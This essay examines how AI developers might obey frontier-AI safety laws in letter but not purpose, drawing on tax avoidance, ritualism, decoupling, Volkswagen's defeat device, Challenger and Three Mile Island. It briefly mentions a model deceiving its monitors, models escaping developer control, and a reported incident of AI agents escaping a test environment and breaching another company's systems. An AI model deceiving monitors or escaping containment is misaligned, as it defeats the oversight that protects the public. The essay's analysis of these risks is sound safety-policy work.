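# Obeying AI safety rules without accepting their purpose, and how to win over the researchers they govern

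## What does it mean to obey a safety rule without accepting its purpose?

AI safety rules are the laws, codes and voluntary pledges meant to get companies to look for and reduce severe dangers in frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The dangers include expert help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and models that escape their developers' control. The rules rest mostly on safety frameworks, in which each developer sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. The developer publishes its framework and reports what it did to follow it.

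A developer can do all of this without changing any of its decisions. In an invented example, executives at a company covered by California's law have already set the release date for a new model when two people on the policy team start writing the framework. The two set the threshold for dangerous capability above what any model on the company's schedule will reach, and they promise that a committee will look at test results before each release. The company runs the tests in the final week, and the committee meets for half an hour and notes that the model falls below the threshold. The company publishes its report on launch day, as the statute allows. The report contains nothing false, but no one delayed, altered or withheld anything because of it.

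Doing what a rule's text requires without serving its purpose, as here, is letter-only compliance. The invented company lacks conviction, which means accepting a rule's purpose as one's own reason for acting.

### Conduct and belief

A company can comply with a safety rule without conviction, meaning that its people don't accept the rule's purpose. Its people can also accept the purpose while the company fails to comply. The examples in the table are invented and use the duties in California's law.

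| | Accepts the purpose | Does not accept the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | Tests put a model just under the developer's danger threshold. The framework would permit release, but managers wait until engineers have built stronger safeguards. | The company described above: a truthful framework, a punctual report, and a release that would have gone ahead in the same form without either. |
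| **Does not comply** | Engineers discover that a model has been deceiving its monitors. They spend three weeks containing the fault and miss the 15-day deadline for reporting it. | Managers hear of the same fault, decide to keep quiet, and budget for the fine. |

A regulator can often tell from a company's filings whether it obeys a safety rule. It is much harder to tell whether the company accepts the rule's purpose, since companies that obey file the same kinds of document on time either way. They behave differently only in situations the rule doesn't address, for instance when a new danger appears that the framework doesn't cover, or when caution would mean spending more than the rule requires.

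In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a limited set of vetted organisations because it was worried about the model's ability to find security holes in software. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta judge that this fitted the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that leading AI companies signed in May 2024. They add that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another company might have decided otherwise. The episode looks like the top left cell, but the inference is hard to make because a company might also hold a model back to protect its reputation.

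Someone can also accept a rule's purpose without approving of the rule itself. An engineer may take the danger of AI-assisted weapons very seriously and still think that a quarterly summary for a state office does nothing to reduce it.

### Measures from outside and from inside

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of measures for getting developers to behave more safely. Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives imposed from outside, and they work even if developers do not share their aim. Laws and institutional policies are the usual examples. The people who write them generally assume that developers do not want the safer design, so they have to include a way to catch and punish those who fall short. Intrinsic measures try to make developers want the safe outcome themselves, for instance by cultivating social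 norms among them. Baum thought that earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones mattered at least as much.

He also claimed that the two interact. People react to a rule imposed from outside, and their reaction can decide whether it succeeds. He noted that laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. His opposite example was amending the United States constitution to ban flag burning. Some people expect this would lead to more burned flags, because burning one would become a protest against government repression of free speech.

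Neither example is evidence about AI. Baum presented the flag case only as something people sometimes believe, and he borrowed from other fields because so little research existed on how to persuade AI developers. In the dog case, neighbours can see a dirty pavement and who left it there, so owners face social pressure even when no officer is near. AI development mostly lacks this visibility, since few outsiders can see a half-hearted safety test. The examples support only the more modest point that the same rule may need heavy policing among people who resent it and very little among people who agree with it.

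### The company, its managers and its technical staff

People in a company act for different reasons, so speaking of what "the company" believes is a convenient simplification. Coglianese and Nash contrast two views of the firm in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*. The traditional view treats the firm as a rational "black box" that calculates its response to the risk of penalties. In the other view, regulators most need to influence what goes on inside the firm.

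The company, as a legal entity, files the documents and pays the fines. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the full set of duties applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

Managers choose release dates and budgets and answer to investors for both. They seldom bear the penalty themselves. CSIS found that many of the frameworks it compared do not require a developer to appoint a senior person to oversee its safety plan, which may reflect industry pressure and lawmakers' reluctance to impose personal accountability.

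The scientists and engineers who build AI models also run the tests. Most of them do not work on safety, and their standing with colleagues probably depends on what their models can do. They may see an extra round of testing as a chore imposed by the legal department. Engineers can also be more worried about safety than the executives above them.

California's lawmakers prepared for that second possibility. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors are not shown complaints about themselves.

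The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff in California rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects them when they report a breach of a statute, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A company that follows only the letter of the rules has breached no statute, so an engineer outside the risk team who thinks the company's tests are meaningless has much less legal protection than a colleague on that team.

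### Three types of rule

How much these people's beliefs matter depends partly on the type of rule. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene.

Prescriptive rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, govern the acting stage and specify equipment or steps. An AI version would be a requirement to train every model with a particular method. Performance-based rules govern the output stage. They require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. An AI version would be a ban on releasing any model that gives a novice workable instructions for a nerve agent. Management-based rules govern the planning stage and require a company to write and follow its own safety plan.

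American food safety rules are an example of the third type. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to chart each stage of production and list its hazards. The plant then identifies its critical control points, the stages at which it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets its own limit for each. It also decides how often to check, writes down what it will do when a reading goes past the limit, and keeps records. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated food has violated the regulation even if its plan was in order.

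Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries where firms differ widely and regulators have trouble measuring the result. Both conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI. They also expect better compliance, because "managers and employers" are more likely to find their own organisation's rules reasonable than the government's. But that claim is about the people in charge, and a research engineer may see a framework from the policy team as one more rule from outside.

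The drawback of flexibility is that the firm makes the important choices instead of the regulator. If the people making those choices think the exercise is pointless, their view shapes the plan. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can produce positive results, but not reliably enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

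More specific rules alone would not solve this problem. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that detailed requirements for frontier AI, while easier to enforce than broad principles, can go out of date quickly and encourage a "box-ticking attitude". They recommend starting mostly with principles and adding detail over time. Under this approach, they say, regulators and third parties must closely watch how developers apply the principles, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

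Under either approach, much depends on safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily work. A company can have a poor safety culture even if its written plan is excellent. The culture shows in small things, such as whether a junior tester can hold up a release and what her manager says to her afterwards.

### What the main AI rules demand

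California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. These large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the internal use of their own models. The law refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and sets none of its own. Developers must review the framework every year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

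Developers must produce a transparency report for each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The legislature declared that it wanted more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

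New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, a new office within the Department of Financial Services oversees the law, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Kodama and Chen read this as requiring more than California does, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two framework duties identical. The final act has no whistleblower provisions.

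Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An audit can expose a company that ignores its framework, but it may not trouble one that faithfully follows a weak framework.

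The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the act. According to Kodama and Chen, the European Commission starts enforcing the act in August 2026.

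The Code comes closer than the American laws to addressing safety culture directly. Signatories commit to letting staff challenge risk decisions openly, keeping risk managers independent, and giving those managers incentives to estimate risk correctly. But a signatory can set up all of this on paper, and staff may still think it unwise to use it.

By June 2026, Congress had not passed a law like these state laws. That month the White House released an executive order that, according to CSIS, set up only a voluntary framework in which participating companies give the federal government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before public release.

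Most of these rules are management-based. A framework under SB 53 is much like a meat plant's plan. In both, the company identifies the hazards, sets its own limits, chooses the remedies and keeps the plan up to date. Some elements are prescriptive, such as the reporting deadlines and the Code's call for independent external evaluators. Performance standards are rarer. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to hold back high-risk models, but CSIS notes that the final text omits this provision.

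SB 53 also lacks the food regulation's backstop. It penalizes large developers for missing or deficient documents, false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their frameworks, unreported incidents, or departures from their own frameworks. It does not penalize releasing a dangerous model in itself, though other laws may cover the resulting harm.

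## How can a rule be obeyed and still fail?

Following the letter of a rule but not its purpose is a much older problem than AI. Lawyers, sociologists and economists have studied it, and similar failures, in tax, nursing homes, car manufacturing and spaceflight. Sometimes a company sets out to defeat the rule, but these failures also happen when everyone involved means well.

### Defeating a rule on purpose

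Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how British companies handled tax and accounting law, called the deliberate version "creative compliance" in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). It means arranging one's conduct to fit the wording of a rule while defeating its aim. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), McBarnet contrasts it with paying a tax bill willingly, paying while complaining, and hiding the money. People who can afford good lawyers may instead rearrange their affairs so that the tax no longer applies.

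One of her examples comes from company accounts in the 1980s. British law made a parent company include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts, so that investors could see the whole group. Company B counted as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. To keep a risky venture out of its accounts, A could split B's shares into two classes, keep one class and give the other to its bank. Each then held 50% and appointed half the directors, so B met neither test. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's directors had one, so on a board of six, A would win every disagreement by six votes to three. Well-known British companies routinely used these "orphan subsidiaries".

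A rule can be obeyed and still fail if the law leaves room for avoidance and someone is willing and able to use it. The law usually does leave room, because legislators compromise and cannot foresee every case. People who use it treat the law as something to turn to their own ends instead of a policy to carry out, and they have the money or expertise to do so. They look for gaps, rigid definitions, and exemptions that they can reshape an activity to fit. Precise wording often helps them. Financial firms in Britain once paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance, a payroll tax. When the government extended the tax to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine.

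Before an authority can punish such a company, it has to win an argument about what the law means, because the company claims to have complied. Even then, the company usually avoids the stigma of fraud. Andrew Fastow was the chief financial officer of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to Legal Business' *Just remember GCs Enron thought it was all perfectly legal*, he later described himself as more of a "chief loophole officer", and lawyers and accountants had approved his work. McBarnet suggests in *After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?* that the fraud trials that followed may have been a missed opportunity, because prosecutors did not directly challenge creative compliance.

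British regulators tried broader principles. Accounting standards required companies to report the substance of a transaction whatever its legal form, and a new Companies Act applied a test of whether the parent dominated the other company in practice. Principles also have a drawback, because a company that can't rely on a rule's words depends on an official's view of the rule's purpose, which it may learn only after it has acted. Schauer (1988) argues in *Formalism* that the language of a rule sometimes can and should restrict the people who apply it.

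An AI developer could use the same technique on California's law by stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations. But a developer the law covers has less need of such techniques than a tax adviser, because the developer sets its own danger thresholds.

### Keeping the procedure and forgetting the goal

Ritualism means faithfully following required procedures while losing sight of, or giving up on, the goal they serve. People can do this without wanting to evade the rules. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1938) used the term for people who give up on a goal they think they can't reach but keep following the approved methods. He expected this mostly from people who had absorbed the methods so thoroughly that they could not abandon them, even when they were getting nowhere.

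In an essay on bureaucracy reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Merton explained how staff can come to value regulations for their own sake. An organisation needs reliable staff, so it trains them to follow regulations strictly and rewards them with promotions and pensions. When a case arises that the rule-writers never imagined, the staff can't adapt, and the organisation fails because of the same discipline that usually makes it efficient.

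His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole and wanted American citizenship. Applicants needed five years of continuous residence in the United States, and Balchen had spent part of that time in Antarctica on an expedition that travelled under the American flag. The naturalisation bureau decided that it could not treat the expedition's base as American soil, so he did not qualify. The officials were applying the residence rule in good faith, but they took it so seriously that they forgot its purpose.

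Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) brought the idea to regulation in *Regulating Aged Care*, after years of following nursing home inspectors in the United States, England and Australia. Inspectors had ordered one American home to put goals in its residents' care plans. The home wrote goals it could hardly miss, such as a resident not putting food in a purse on three days of the week. For three weeks, the same home had been giving many residents their 8 p.m. sleeping pills at 8 a.m.

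The inspectors also followed procedure without commitment to its purpose. They thought the home should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time in another case and they did not want to go through that again. The home had been free to decide how difficult its targets would be, as an AI developer is under California's law.

Braithwaite and colleagues think politics encourages ritualism. A scandal creates demand for action, and a new rule is the quickest thing a politician can offer. It costs the government almost nothing because inspectors rarely get extra time to enforce it, so they spend a little less time on every older rule. Companies also contribute. When a nursing home fails a vague standard, it complains that a similar home passed. Its trade association then asks for tighter wording, and campaigners agree because they think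 vague standards are unenforceable, so one broad standard becomes two narrow ones, and later four.

By 1986 American nursing homes faced more than 500 federal standards, and most states had at least as many of their own. One inspector said his colleagues repeatedly used about a tenth of the state rules and never used most of the others. A team in Chicago saw dietary problems that looked too serious to check in the time available, so it recorded every dietary standard as met and left the problems for a dietician to inspect two weeks later. These findings fit Braithwaite and Braithwaite's argument in *The Politics of Legalism* that regulators do not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague ones.

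An inspection that begins as a prepared performance can still turn into a real discussion of how a rule should apply. In *Performing Regulation*, Heimer and Gazley report seeing this in some of the inspections they watched at five HIV clinics.

### Separating the official structure from the work

Organisations can keep formal policies for outsiders to see while their staff work differently day to day. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called this decoupling. They expected it where an organisation's survival depends on looking properly run because outsiders can't easily judge its results. They had in mind schools, government offices, and research and development units, which use uncertain methods to produce things that are hard to appraise. Companies that build frontier models partly fit that description, since customers can judge whether a model writes good code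 but not whether it is safe.

Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that adopt the departments, policies and programmes that laws, professions and public opinion treat as signs of good management. These are often too general for the particular work being done, and they soon get in its way. An organisation that refuses them loses support, but admitting that they don't suit the work would discredit it. Managers therefore keep the structure but let it control less of what people do. They describe goals vaguely, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". They also delegate to professionals without supervising them, and avoid collecting figures on results.

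Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies tend to take an organisation's credentials and official descriptions at face value rather than inspect its work. An inspection implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest, which damages the trust the organisation depends on.

Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory for others to test and took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. Staff may work hard informally to make up for procedures that don't fit. An AI company's official risk committee might be useless while its engineers argue seriously about risks over lunch, and at another company with the same committee, people might not discuss the risks at all. A company that keeps one framework for the law and a different policy for its own releases has an opportunity to decouple, but having two documents doesn't prove that it has.

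### Companies shaping what compliance means

Courts can make these official structures more important by accepting them as proof of compliance. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, traced this process with Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999). They studied the internal grievance procedures that employers set up for staff who complained of discrimination. American civil rights law banned discrimination but gave employers little detail on how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended grievance procedures, partly by arguing that they would protect employers in court, and employers copied one another.

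Courts then gave legal value to procedures that employers had adopted as a gesture of compliance. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedure. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the presence of such structures, without looking closely at whether they worked.

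This process starts with a vague law and professionals whose job is to interpret it. It can turn a good practice into a legal expectation. The danger is that companies choose a practice for its cost or appearance, and courts adopt it before anyone has checked that it works.

AI law leaves plenty of room for developers to obey a rule without serving its purpose. California asks large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If the industry settles on a short round of tests in the week before launch, a judge later deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might treat those tests as the standard, because every other developer ran them too.

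### Resentment

Strict enforcement can cause the half-hearted compliance it is meant to remedy. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan explained why in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American inspectors and the businesses they visited. They were concerned with unreasonable regulation, meaning demands that bring little of the intended benefit at a particular site or cost far more than they are worth. Even a rule that makes sense for most factories can be pointless in a particular one.

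After a scandal, legislators stop trusting inspectors to use their judgement. Inspectors protect themselves by citing every violation they find, including harmless ones. They then treat a manager who has been trying to run a safe plant the same as one who has not. He may stop volunteering information, call his lawyer, and do exactly what the citation requires. The inspector gets the violation corrected but loses a source of information, which can matter more than the violation did because staff know about hazards that no rule covers.

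An engineer who must complete a form on biological weapons every time she fixes a minor bug may start to fill in all her safety forms without thinking, including the one that matters.

Bardach and Kagan relied heavily on interviews and examples, which can show that resentment of this kind exists but not how common it is. Managers also have an interest in calling an expensive rule unreasonable. An inspector who overlooks violations to preserve a good relationship may protect the company instead of the public.

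### When a fine replaces a moral reason

A penalty can weaken people's own reasons for behaving well even if they don't resent it. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when they came late a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres had no fine, for comparison.

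In the centres with the fine, the number of parents who came late rose over several weeks and settled at about twice its original level, while the comparison centres showed no such increase. The six centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but the number of late parents did not return to its original level.

The study's title, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), gives one explanation. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher's kindness. Once there was a fine, the parent could see the extra time as a cheap service, and still see it that way after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not involve morals. Parents may not have known what the centre would do about lateness, and perhaps feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. They learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was trivial. They would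 remember this after the fine ended, so the lasting increase in lateness fits both explanations.

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often undermine people's moral or public-spirited motives, an effect economists call crowding out. Incentives can also strengthen those motives, though this seems to be less common. The effect depends largely on what people infer from the incentive about the person who imposed it and about how they ought to behave.

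Ireland's levy on plastic bags is a useful contrast. In 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, the government began charging shoppers 15 cents per bag. Bag use fell by around 90%, according to Frank Convery, Simon McDonnell and Susana Ferreira in *The Most Popular Tax in Europe?* (2007). The Irish charge was small too, but it came with a public explanation of its purpose. The charge was also hard to avoid, and shoppers could easily bring their own bags, so the explanation may not account for the whole drop.

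Later research therefore supports the claim that penalties sometimes displace moral reasons, but not that they usually backfire. A much larger fine might well have made the parents in Haifa punctual. The result may not apply to AI companies, because a board of directors with legal advisers is unlike a parent deciding when to leave work. Small fines are the most plausible risk, because executives could come to see California's maximum fine of $1 million as the price of not reporting an incident, and a developer can easily afford that.

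### Doing well only on what inspectors check

A regulator usually can't observe safety directly, so it checks a stand-in such as a test result, and a company can then concentrate on that result. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars that it sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. In a notice of September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency described software that could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

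Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. According to the statement of facts it accepted, supervisors had concluded that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American limits and still appealed to enough customers, so they had engineers design the software instead.

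American law prohibits such "defeat devices", so Volkswagen broke the letter of the law as well as defeating its purpose. Honest companies can have a milder form of the same problem. An AI developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests using only the kinds that appear in a standard test. The model's good score would then be little evidence of how it responds to requests phrased differently.

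Even staff who care about safety may drift in this direction when audits become more demanding, because their time is limited. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer strongly rewards a task it can measure, employees may neglect the tasks it can't. Teachers paid according to test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

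A small model adapted from their work illustrates this for safety staff. Its numbers are invented. Staff choose an amount *m* of audited effort, such as running required tests and writing reports, and an amount *u* of unaudited effort, such as following up a strange result that no rule covers. They choose the amounts that maximise

wm + cu − (m² + u²)/2 − kmu

Here *w* is the pressure to pass audits and *c* is conviction, which leads staff to find unaudited work worthwhile even though nobody rewards it. The squared terms make each additional hour more tiring than the one before. The last term makes the two kinds of work compete, because an hour spent on one makes the other more tiring, and this effect grows with *k*.

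Staff add effort of each kind until a little more would cost as much as it brings. For audited work this gives w = m + ku, and for unaudited work c = u + km. Solving the two equations together gives

u = (c − kw)/(1 − k²) and m = (w − kc)/(1 − k²)

These hold when *k* lies between 0 and 1 and neither amount comes out negative. The table uses k = 0.5.

| Situation | Audit pressure (w) | Conviction (c) | Audited effort (m) | Unaudited effort (u) |
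|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stronger audits | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Stronger audits, more conviction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger audits, less conviction | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.47 | 0.07 |

When audit pressure rises from 1 to 1.5, audited effort doubles and unaudited effort halves. An auditor would see a clear improvement. If conviction also rises to 1.5, unaudited effort rises to 1, higher than at the start, while audited effort is lower than under stronger audits alone. The last row adds the day-care effect, with stronger audits reducing conviction to 0.8, and almost nobody does the work that auditors can't see.

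The result depends on *k*. If the two kinds of work did not compete, *k* would be zero and stronger audits would leave unaudited effort unchanged. If a required test gave engineers data that helped them look for other dangers, *k* would be negative and stronger audits would increase unaudited effort. So an audit that requires useful experiments may do less damage than one that requires long reports.

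The model treats the staff as one person, although a manager can overrule an engineer who wants to keep investigating. It measures effort rather than safety, but audited work may be what prevents an accident, and staff with strong convictions can work hard on the wrong danger. It also leaves out faked results, auditors who change what they check, and the possibility that doing the work makes people more convinced.

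### Getting used to warning signs

People can also keep the same goals and work as hard as ever while their idea of an acceptable risk slowly changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. She called it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from a safety standard as normal.

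The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had seen erosion on the seals after earlier flights and documented it openly. They took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable, which made the next launch easier to approve. Repeated delays added pressure to launch. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but NASA went ahead. By then, those who wanted to wait had to show that a launch was unsafe, whereas earlier those who wanted to fly would have had to show that it was safe.

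Vaughan concluded that the managers believed the launch was safe and had reached that belief by following their organisation's procedures. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. This kind of failure is therefore difficult to prevent by adding more procedures.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies work under conditions that produce this kind of drift. The companies compete to release models quickly, and a model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes people more confident in both the model and the tests. Safety researchers may learn things that never reach the executives who decide on a release. The companies also largely write and run the evaluations meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed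 in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator.

California's law would allow a developer's safety standards to loosen gradually, since developers may revise their own frameworks if they explain the change. Suppose a model comes out slightly above a danger threshold. After examining it carefully, the staff decide that the threshold was too cautious, so they raise it and release the model, and nothing bad happens. The next model would be judged against the higher threshold. After several years, the developer could be releasing models that its original framework would have stopped, without having broken the law.

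The evidence that this is happening is indirect, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but studies of accidents and unsafe habits can't show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid them. They also cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that the danger is real, but not that staff had grown used to smaller warnings beforehand.

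AI companies also differ from NASA in the 1980s because they employ large safety teams and many of their staff know the literature on organisational failure. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does little if the pressures stay the same, though they concede this is easier to assert than verify. They propose checking by comparing successive versions of each company's framework with events at the time. A company is probably learning if its thresholds change mainly after new safety findings, and probably drifting if they loosen mainly after a competitor releases a model.

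## What happened in reactors, mines and hospitals when staff were not convinced?

Staff in nuclear plants, coal mines, nursing homes and operating theatres can satisfy safety rules on paper while working unsafely. Investigators and researchers have gone into all four kinds of workplace to see how staff applied the rules, and their findings are some of the best available evidence on whether staff's opinion of a rule matters when lives depend on it.

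### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a pump fault shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing what it had lost, and about half of the core melted.

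President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission examined the utility, its main suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulated the plant. It traced the accident to a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures. The commission judged the equipment good enough that, without the human failures, the accident would have been only a minor incident.

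The commission faulted the NRC's regulations as well as the operators. The regulations had become so long and complex that the utility, its suppliers and the agency put immense effort into making sure that plants complied, and people came to treat compliance as the same thing as safety. The commission thought that regulations on this scale could themselves become "a negative factor in nuclear safety", and that safety would come only from people with "an absorbing concern" for it.

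Its main example was engineers' focus on large pipe breaks. Regulators and companies had asked which equipment failure would be the worst, and one answer was a break in the huge pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. They studied this accident thoroughly, designed plants to survive it, and assumed that a plant able to handle the worst case could handle anything smaller.

After a large break, people have no time to react, so the equipment has to respond automatically. But a small leak may develop slowly, and the outcome can depend on whether the operators understand what is happening. Studying large breaks therefore taught engineers little about what operators needed to know. Combinations of small faults are also much more likely than a huge break. At Three Mile Island, the faults were less dramatic than those the engineers had analysed, but they confused the people in charge.

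A similar incident had occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the later accident.

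AI rules could narrow developers' attention in a similar way. California's law defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single large incident. A developer might analyse a few such disasters in detail and give little thought to how several minor faults could combine to cause one.

The Kemeny Commission found that after years without evidence that a plant had hurt any member of the public, people in the nuclear industry had come to believe that plants were safe enough. Its findings don't show that staff rejected the purpose of the rules. They wanted to prevent accidents and thought they had largely succeeded. This looks more like the drift Vaughan described at NASA than contempt for regulation.

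The commission also studied one accident in depth and said it had not examined the whole industry. Other plants operated under the same regulations without a comparable accident, but the commission did not compare their staff with those at Three Mile Island. It found that the operators were poorly trained, which could explain their mistakes whatever they thought of the rules. Its call for an absorbing concern with safety was reasonable, and the industry soon set up its own inspection body, but the commission could not test whether such a concern would have prevented the accident.

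### One safety system in different mines

Australian mines allow a better comparison because one company imposed the same safety system on several sites, with different results. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied 13 mines owned by two companies, which they called Minerals Inc and Coal Company, in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*. They spent two days at each mine and interviewed 151 people there, about half of them managers, and 12 people from corporate management. The companies also gave them injury statistics and audit results.

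Senior managers at Minerals Inc had introduced common standards about seven years earlier because the company's safety record was disappointing. Each mine had to run a safety management system, undergo audits and use a shared database. Managers also had to carry out "safety observations", in which they watched how people worked. This was management-based regulation within a company, with head office acting as the regulator.

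Two years later, Gunningham and Sinclair (2011) published *‘Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast’*, a more detailed study of five coal mines belonging to one company, which they did not name. The number of mines, the system and the results match those of Minerals Inc, so the paper is probably a fuller account of the same mines and not independent confirmation.

Each mine's score combined five years of injury rates and audit results, with the latest year counting five times as much as the earliest. A lower score meant a better record.

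| Mine | Score | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | Underground; closed after severe conflict between workers and managers, then reopened with selected staff |
| B | 62% | Open-cut; also closed after conflict and reopened with selected staff |
| C | 77% | Remote; high turnover of managers; many workers from local farms with no mining background |
| D | 96% | Lasting anger over a strike about four years earlier, during which managers kept cutting coal |
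| E | 98% | Constant fear of closure; ageing workforce; long hostility between workers and managers |

Physical conditions do not explain the ranking well. Open-cut mining is arguably safer than underground mining, but one of the two best mines was open-cut and the other was underground. Both had been among the company's worst performers before head office introduced the common system.
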